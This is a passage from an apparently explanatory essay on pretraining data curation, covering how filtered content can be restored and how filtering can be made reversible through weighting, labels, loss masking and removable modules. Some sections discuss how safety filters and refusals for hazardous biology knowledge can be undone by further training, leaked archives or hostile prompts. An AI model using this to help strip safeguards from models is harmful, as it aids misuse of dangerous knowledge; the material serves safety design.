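Restoring a filtered language poses a difficulty that restoring online argument doesn't, because developers fix the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before pretraining. Most of the tokenizer's vocabulary comes from the kinds of text that were common in the data used to build it. If filters had already removed most of a language from that data, the tokenizer breaks the language's words into many small pieces. Further training can teach the model the language but can't change how the tokenizer splits it.

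Liquid AI extended its tokenizer from about 65,000 entries to 128,000. Almost all the old tokens stayed the same, and each new one corresponded to a sequence of old tokens. Smith and colleagues set the internal vector for each new token to the average of the old ones:

E(new token) = (1/N) × [E(t₁) + … + E(t_N)].

Changing the tokenizer alone lowered the model's average score by 5.8 points. Training only the new vectors on 600 billion tokens recovered 4.8 of those points, and training all the parameters on another 400 billion tokens recovered the rest. Training all the parameters from the start made the parts of the model that already worked worse. The new tokenizer needs 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi, 2.6 times fewer for Vietnamese and 4 times fewer for Thai, which makes the model faster and cheaper to use in those languages.

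A smaller project may do better to keep the original tokenizer. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports continued pretraining of a Llama and a Qwen model on one gigabyte of Nepali and one of English. For both models, the original vocabulary gave the lowest loss on new Nepali text. The best extended vocabulary cut the number of tokens in Nepali text by 61% for Llama and 77% for Qwen, but the Qwen model's loss was 0.07 bits per byte higher. The models with the extended vocabulary trained on fewer than 300 million tokens, which was probably too few to learn the new tokens well. Liquid AI used about 2,000 times as many for its new vectors alone. Although half of the training text was English, all the Llama versions also ended slightly worse at English than the original model, at 0.798 to 0.804 bits per byte instead of 0.788.

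The computing for continued pretraining can cost little when text is scarce. Kotha and Liang continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, and one pass through that text costs about $32 by the earlier formula. Adding replay raised the model's accuracy on a reasoning test by two percentage points.

With enough text in one language, starting afresh eventually becomes the better choice. In *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs, the researchers trained 2-billion-parameter models on single languages, either from scratch or from a multilingual checkpoint. Continuing from the checkpoint usually gave better results with less than 144 billion tokens, and starting afresh did with more than 283 billion. In between, the answer depended on the language. The researchers estimate the compute at which starting afresh overtakes as

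C ≈ 1.1 million × N^1.65,

where N is the number of parameters. This gives about 200 billion tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model and, if the relation holds at that size, about 500 billion for one with 8 billion. The paper also prints a constant nine times as large, but that doesn't fit its own results for 2 billion parameters.

The researchers don't explain the crossover, which may be another sign that models become worse at learning as they train. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the checkpoint and covers only performance in the target language. A developer who starts over and wants to keep the model's other knowledge would have to retrain on the whole corpus, so continuing makes sense for much larger additions than these thresholds suggest.

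One advantage of retraining is that the new model can be bigger. Longpre and colleagues estimate that quadrupling the number of languages without reducing performance in any of them takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Continued pretraining normally keeps the number of parameters fixed, so a large addition has to share the existing parameters with what the model has already learned.

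### Multiplying scarce text

When little text is left, a developer can have another model rewrite it. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3 million tokens that had made Llama 3 8B worse. Their method, EntiGraph, has a language model list the people, places and ideas in each document, then write about how pairs and groups of three of these are related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens.

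Llama 3 8B trained on these synthetic tokens for two passes, with replay, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Simple paraphrases of the same documents helped much less, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens because improvement was slow. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which makes the method part of a wider programme, also reports that repeated rephrasing quickly becomes less useful.

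It may seem odd that a model can learn more from text that contains no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain this by treating a document as a network of relations. If one sentence connects A to B and another connects B to C, a model trained on the document may learn both connections but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph writes that connection out. In their simplified model, the share of all relations that the trained model knows after t rounds of rewriting is about

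p + K × [1 − Σ μ_k (1 − a_k)^t].

Here p is the share of relations stated in the source, K depends on how many others a reader could work out from it, and the weights μ_k describe how many relations are found at each rate a_k. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and knowledge levels off at p + K. Rewriting the source cannot add relations that don't follow from it.

Rewriting a hundred surviving threads could therefore produce thousands of discussions of the same arguments, but it would not restore a forum abbreviation that appears in none of them. Rewriting also changes the style. EntiGraph generates analytical notes about a document, which help a model learn facts but would teach it little about how strangers interrupt and tease each other.

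Two training passes through the synthetic text cost about $145 at the earlier prices, not counting replay. Generating that text probably costs more, since even at $1 per million tokens, 455 million tokens would cost $455.

### Supplying the text in the prompt

The remedy that takes the least compute is to put the relevant text in the model's prompt, with no further training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use missing facts when the prompt supplied them, and Yang and colleagues tested the approach on a whole collection of documents. They gave Llama 3 8B, without further training, a search system that found relevant passages for each question. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 60.4%, which was four points higher than the accuracy reached by training on synthetic text. Combining search with synthetic training gave 62.6%.

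A model may not understand the text it is given. The search system retrieved passages from the right document for 99.6% of the questions, but the model answered only about 60% correctly. GPT-4, a stronger model, got 86% right when it had the full document. A small filtered model may lack the background to interpret the missing text even when that text is retrieved for it.

The extra text also uses compute every time someone asks a question. Reading 5,000 extra tokens takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10¹³ operations. After about 550,000 questions, the total equals the compute used for the synthetic training. Storing the model's computations for passages that come up often would raise that number.

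Search works best when the missing information is clear from the question. If a user asks about the plot of a particular film, the system can look for threads about that film. Moderation is harder, because the tool must detect that an innocent-looking phrase is an insult before it can search for an explanation. Looking up every phrase would be slow and would bring in a lot of irrelevant text.

### Costs that cheaper computing won't reduce

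Cheaper computing lowers the price of training, pilot runs and synthetic text, but not of text that people have to write, record or license. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore removed knowledge, the data already cost far more than the training, and the difference could be even larger for a dialect with few written records.

Developers also have to repeat safety work, even if the restored text is harmless, because further training on ordinary subjects like chemistry can weaken a model's refusals. Replaying some safety examples is an easy fix, but developers have to test the new model to know whether it worked, and people have to design those tests and judge unclear results. The amount of this work depends more on how many versions a developer releases than on how much text each one adds.

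Finally, continued pretraining requires the model's weights. Users of a commercial model can add text to the prompt, and sometimes fine-tune the model through the company's service, but they can't use continued pretraining to restore a removed domain unless the company agrees to do it. People who download open models can run the training themselves, but they usually get only the final checkpoint, after the learning rate has fallen. Kotha and Liang ask developers to also release the checkpoint from before the learning rate falls and the optimizer's running record of past updates. Without these, an outsider may need several times as much text to get the same result.

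## How can data be curated so that the choice stays reversible?

The team that filtered out online argument could have acted on its low opinion of that text in a way that was easier to reverse. It could have reduced the text's share of the training data, labelled it, or trained a separate part of the model on it. It could also have filtered the text out but kept a copy.

| Option | How to reverse it | Main cost | What it fails to prevent |
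|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the share | Train a little more on the text | Compute spent on text the developer values less | The model learns the text and may imitate it |
| Label the text | Ask for a different label in the prompt | Scoring the whole corpus | Anyone who controls the prompt can do the same |
| Train a separate part | Switch that part back on | Slower, more complicated training | Related knowledge stays in the rest of the model |
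| Filter and keep a copy | Continue pretraining on the copy | Storage now, another training run later | The model lacks the text until someone pays for that run |

### Reducing the share

A hard cut-off keeps every document above a certain score and none below it. Soft weighting makes low-scoring documents rarer instead. *QuRating* (2024) describes a sampling rule that covers both:

chance of drawing document i ∝ exp(s_i / τ).

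Here s_i is the document's quality score and τ is a setting called the temperature. If two documents differ by one point, the sampler is 2.7 times as likely to draw the better one at τ = 1, and about 150 times as likely at τ = 0.2. When τ is near zero, the rule becomes a hard cut-off, and when τ is very high, quality has no effect.

Suppose the team had cut online argument from 2% of its trillion tokens to 0.5%, leaving 5 billion tokens. An expression that appeared 10,000 times in the full text would still appear about 2,500 times, and one that appeared 100 times would appear about 25 times. The model might not learn some of the rarer expressions, but it would still learn the genre.

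Soft weighting can also produce better models. Ettinger and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, choosing web text either by a cut-off (the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5%) or by their graded curve, which repeats better documents more often. The graded curve gave errors of 1.000 bits per byte on general questions, 0.740 on mathematics and 0.719 on code, compared with 1.031, 0.843 and 0.880 for the best cut-off in each subject. The graded curve also drops the bottom 40% of documents, so the result supports grading the text a developer keeps but doesn't support keeping all of it.

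The AI company Reflection found a similar benefit for Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), graded weights made training about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the same text evenly. The best share of text to keep also grew with scale, from the top three of twenty quality tiers in the smallest test models to the top six in the largest. Reflection kept nine for the final model. Even so, simple rules had already removed 68% of the deduplicated English web text before this step, and only about 14% of that text remained after it.

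Hard cut-offs sometimes work better than soft weighting. *ScalingFilter* (2024) reports that keeping only the top-scoring documents worked best with its quality score, which doesn't compare documents with a reference collection of good text. Soft weighting may therefore help partly by correcting for bias in scores that rely on such a collection.

### Keeping everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether developers need quality filters if they have enough compute. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes and measured the loss on three cleaner collections of text.

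For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions. For a 15-million-parameter model, it had still not overtaken four of the five after 100 billion tokens of training. Mohri and colleagues also tried adding documents with their words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model trained with these documents ended up better than one trained on the original sample alone, except with the largest addition, eight times the size of the sample, where the loss was still falling when training stopped.

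Their explanation is that a large model can handle bad text with components that don't interfere with the rest. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks with separate inputs:

lowest possible error = noise + Σ σ_j², summed over j > r.

The values σ_j, in descending order, measure how much there is to learn along each independent direction, and r is the number of directions the model can represent. If r is large enough to cover them all, the sum is zero and adding a bad task doesn't harm the others. If r is smaller, the tasks compete for those r directions, which matches the earlier finding that small models fail to learn rare facts because ordinary text uses up their capacity.

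At current training scales, a developer with a fixed budget still has a reason to filter out junk. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before the unfiltered text beat a standard filter. It needed three passes when the sample had 2 billion tokens and ten when it had 10 billion. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the unfiltered text would do better at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far.

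The experiments also measured only prediction error in base models, so they don't show whether a model trained on everything would write more abuse, or how it would respond to post-training. False text may also do more harm than garbled text. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France. But when they checked pages related to four subjects, those supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

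The results for online argument are encouraging, since coherent threads are much more informative than shuffled words. A large model could probably learn from these threads without getting worse at other text.

### Labelling text

Labeling a text lets the model learn from it without imitating it by default. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) calls this conditional training. Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored every sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence along with their markers. To get inoffensive text, the user starts the output with the "good" marker.

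In the mixture formula, the label changes w_k when the model generates text, but not p_k. A developer who changes their mind can switch to the other label without further training.

Korbak and colleagues tested this on models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. It reduced the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. They also tried removing low-scoring documents. This was competitive, but it reduced general ability more than any other method in two of the three tasks, avoiding personal information and writing well-formatted code.

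Labels worked best when used from the start of pretraining. For personal information, a model trained with labels throughout had an error score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were added for only the last half of the tokens and 0.0023 for roughly the last tenth. To get the full benefit, a developer therefore has to decide what to label before knowing which judgements will prove controversial. Labels also didn't stop determined users, as the model's output kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly effective hostile prompts.

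*Safety Pretraining* applies the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. As the model writes, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tag only in fine-tuning.

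In the same experiments, 43.8% of harmful requests succeeded on a model trained only on the safest text, compared with 38.8% on a model trained on everything. The researchers attribute the higher rate to the model never having seen the patterns it should refuse.

Developers can label text without marking it as good or bad. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters whose developers labelled each pretraining example with its type, language, domain and source. Such labels may also save compute. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with detailed labels did as well as one trained on 100 billion without labels, though coarse labels had no effect.

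Descriptive labels are probably easier to revise than judgements. If a developer marks a thread as "bad" and later changes their mind, the model has still learned to group it with everything else marked the same way. A label such as "forum discussion, films" stays accurate even if the developer's opinion of forums changes.

### Reading without writing

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that conditional training still teaches a model to write harmful text, and that people who download the model can manipulate the labels. They propose showing the model toxic sentences without training it to predict them. The model is still trained to predict the harmless sentences that follow, which encourages it to understand the toxic ones. Rathi and Radford used the same technique, loss masking, on medical text. A stronger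 variant trains the model to give toxic tokens a lower probability.

Wang and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens, 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. With either variant, simple classifiers on the model's activations separated toxic from harmless comments better than they did for the original model or for one trained normally on the same documents. The model's writing did not become more toxic. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain didn't come just from learning Reddit's style.

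This is also close to the missing test of whether later training can repair a toxicity-filtered model. OLMo's developers had filtered its corpus for toxicity, and Wang and colleagues chose documents that failed the same filter. Their result suggests that later training on such text improves recognition of toxicity. But without a comparison to the same model pretrained on unfiltered data, it doesn't show how much of the deficit from filtering the training removed.

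Masking text in a dialect might produce a model that understands the dialect's speakers but doesn't imitate them. If the developer later wanted the model to write in the dialect, the model would have to learn that separately.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the contested subject. They call their method selective gradient masking and tested it by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 units in the feed-forward block. Each article's label determines which parameters it changes:

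| Article | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer can set the reserved parameters to zero to remove the model's knowledge of biology, and keep a second copy of the model with those parameters intact.

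The method can limit the effect of biology articles mistakenly left unlabelled, because once labelled biology has shaped the reserved part, other biology tends to change mostly that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about 1 million tokens. A filter that missed the same 144 million tokens would have let the model learn from all of them.

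On Wikipedia, masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, but it slowed general learning by 5% to 6%. Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens of biology after masking, the same as after a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 85 million after a filter for biology alone, and only 13 million after unlearning with RMU.

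The figure for the narrower filter is much larger than the one Glarou and Jaggi found for medicine. The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and restoration took nearly two thirds of that number, or 2.3% of the whole corpus. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed 0.0005%. The difference is probably due partly to the test text. Wikipedia articles on biology and history are written in much the same style, so a model can't match the loss on biology just by learning a new genre.

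Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules to each feed-forward block:

output = core(h) + Σ m_i × module_i(h).

Here h is the input to the block, and m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if off. In the main experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. For virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training then always adjusts the module, but adjusts the core only half the time. For general text, training always adjusts the core. In one batch out of five, it also switches on a random module and adjusts that, so that the core learns to work with or without the module.

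One GRAM model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. Raising a module's contribution from zero to one restored performance on its subject to the level of an ordinary model and left general performance unchanged. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, GRAM with its modules off removed the unwanted subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. It predicted them as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered models.

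Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison, with full labels, in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between filtered and ordinary models on the removed subjects grew with model size. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, and GRAM's score on the retained subject was unexpectedly high at 5 billion, so the exact values at those sizes are uncertain.

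Nobody has shown that these separations survive post-training, and Roland and colleagues measured loss rather than performance on real tasks. Subjects that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate cleanly. Online argument would be much harder to separate from other text than Spanish or Lisp, because people argue about everything and mostly in ordinary words.

### Filtering with a way back

A developer who filters can remove less text. C4's filter removed a whole page if it contained one word from a list. *FLUX* (2026) reports that removing only the offending lines, along with other improvements, kept more text and produced better models than two existing pipelines. In forum threads, however, removing a rude remark leaves behind replies to a missing comment.

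Sorting text by subject before filtering also helps. Reflection separated mathematics, code and science pages from the rest of the web and gave them their own filters. The usual general-purpose rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the tokens that Reflection kept in each of these subjects, about 1.8 trillion tokens in total.

When O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, they found that putting extra general biology text in its place prevented most of the damage to harmless, related knowledge. This doesn't make the filtering easier to reverse, because the replacements contain none of the withheld facts.

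Rewriting keeps some of those facts. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a language model to improve discarded low-quality documents, and *Safety Pretraining* does something similar with harmful ones. In one of its examples, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and child. The part printed in the paper explains that lynching was connected to racism, but omits the town, the year, and the fact that people bought such postcards as souvenirs. A developer who later wants those details needs the original caption.

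Storing the original text takes little space. At about four bytes per token, the team's 20 billion tokens of online argument would take up about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

An archive is only useful if training on it later works, and Roland and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They pretrained models without the four specialist subjects, then added each subject through a small adapter trained on a mixture of specialist and general text. These models did about as well as models that had the subject throughout pretraining. But each subject had only about 40 million tokens, an amount that suits small adapters, and combining several adapters made the model worse, while combining GRAM's modules did not.

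The archive should also record why each document is in it. Ettinger and colleagues list how many documents each of their rules removed, with length rules, for example, removing 40% of an initial 252.6 billion. Such totals help outsiders understand a filter, but reversing one decision requires each document's score and the rule that removed it. *Safety Pretraining* proposes a standard report card for datasets, but the card describes the harmful content that remains, not what the developer removed.

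Detailed records can reveal useful text that a single score misses. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) describes labelling low-priority web text along several dimensions and filtering it again. Selecting by timeliness alone, one of the new labels, made middle-tier text more useful for reasoning and coding than the unfiltered top tier. A developer who had deleted the middle tier because of its quality score could not have done this.

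### When reversal should be hard

A developer may want hazardous knowledge to be as hard as possible to restore. For example, a company might plan to release a 6.9-billion-parameter model for anyone to download and want it to lack detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous. Reducing the share of text on this subject would leave some of the knowledge in the model. Labelling the text would be worse, since anyone with the model could prompt it with the label for dangerous text.

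Filtering gives better protection, but keeping an archive of the removed text weakens it. Shilov and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology classifier led to the removal of more than 8% of the training data, or at least 44 billion tokens from a corpus of 550 billion. At the prices used earlier, one training pass through all the removed text would cost about $6,000. An outsider without the archive might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text, and might not know what to look for. If the archive leaked, they would have a ready-made dataset for undoing the filter.

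The company might therefore delete the withheld text, or guard it as carefully as the weights of an unfiltered model. It could also use GRAM and remove the virology module before release, while keeping the complete model for approved researchers. This lets the company reverse the choice without letting the public do so. Active suppression during pretraining could make the removed knowledge even harder to restore. None of these methods stops someone from giving the model dangerous documents in a prompt, so the company would still need other safeguards.

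Now suppose the same company filters out online argument because it finds forums unpleasant. A volunteer group that runs discussion boards downloads an 8-billion-parameter version to moderate them. Continued pretraining on the 20 billion missing tokens, with 25% replay, would cost about $4,200, and repeating post-training on the scale of Apertus would add $25,000. The group would first have to find the threads and get permission to use them. It probably can't afford to reverse the filter, even though it had no say in it and gains nothing from it.

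If the company had kept the threads as a small share of the training data, the group might need only a small adjustment. If that took additional training equal to 0.2% of the earlier training, the amount Tice and colleagues needed to shift a default, it would cost about $320. This estimate is optimistic because moderation is a harder task than theirs, but the group could afford even several times that amount.

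Keeping text can also harm other people. Someone whose private messages are in the corpus may want them permanently removed, and people who are often targets of abuse have good reason to want a model that doesn't write it. But a small group can usually make an existing model more polite, or screen its output, much more easily than it can teach the model a missing way of speaking. For contested language, keeping and labelling the text is therefore the better default, with masking for text that a model should recognize but not write.

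Many pages are hard to classify as "hazardous" or "contested". A page on drug doses can help someone avoid an overdose or cause one, and some people regard frank writing about sexuality as a danger to children while others depend on it for health advice. The developer who sorts such pages is also deciding how easily others can reverse the choice. A public record of the reasons would let people challenge that decision. For a contested page, the record could name the rule and link to the original. For hazardous pages, it should give only the category and the number of documents removed, because links would help people who would misuse the pages find them.
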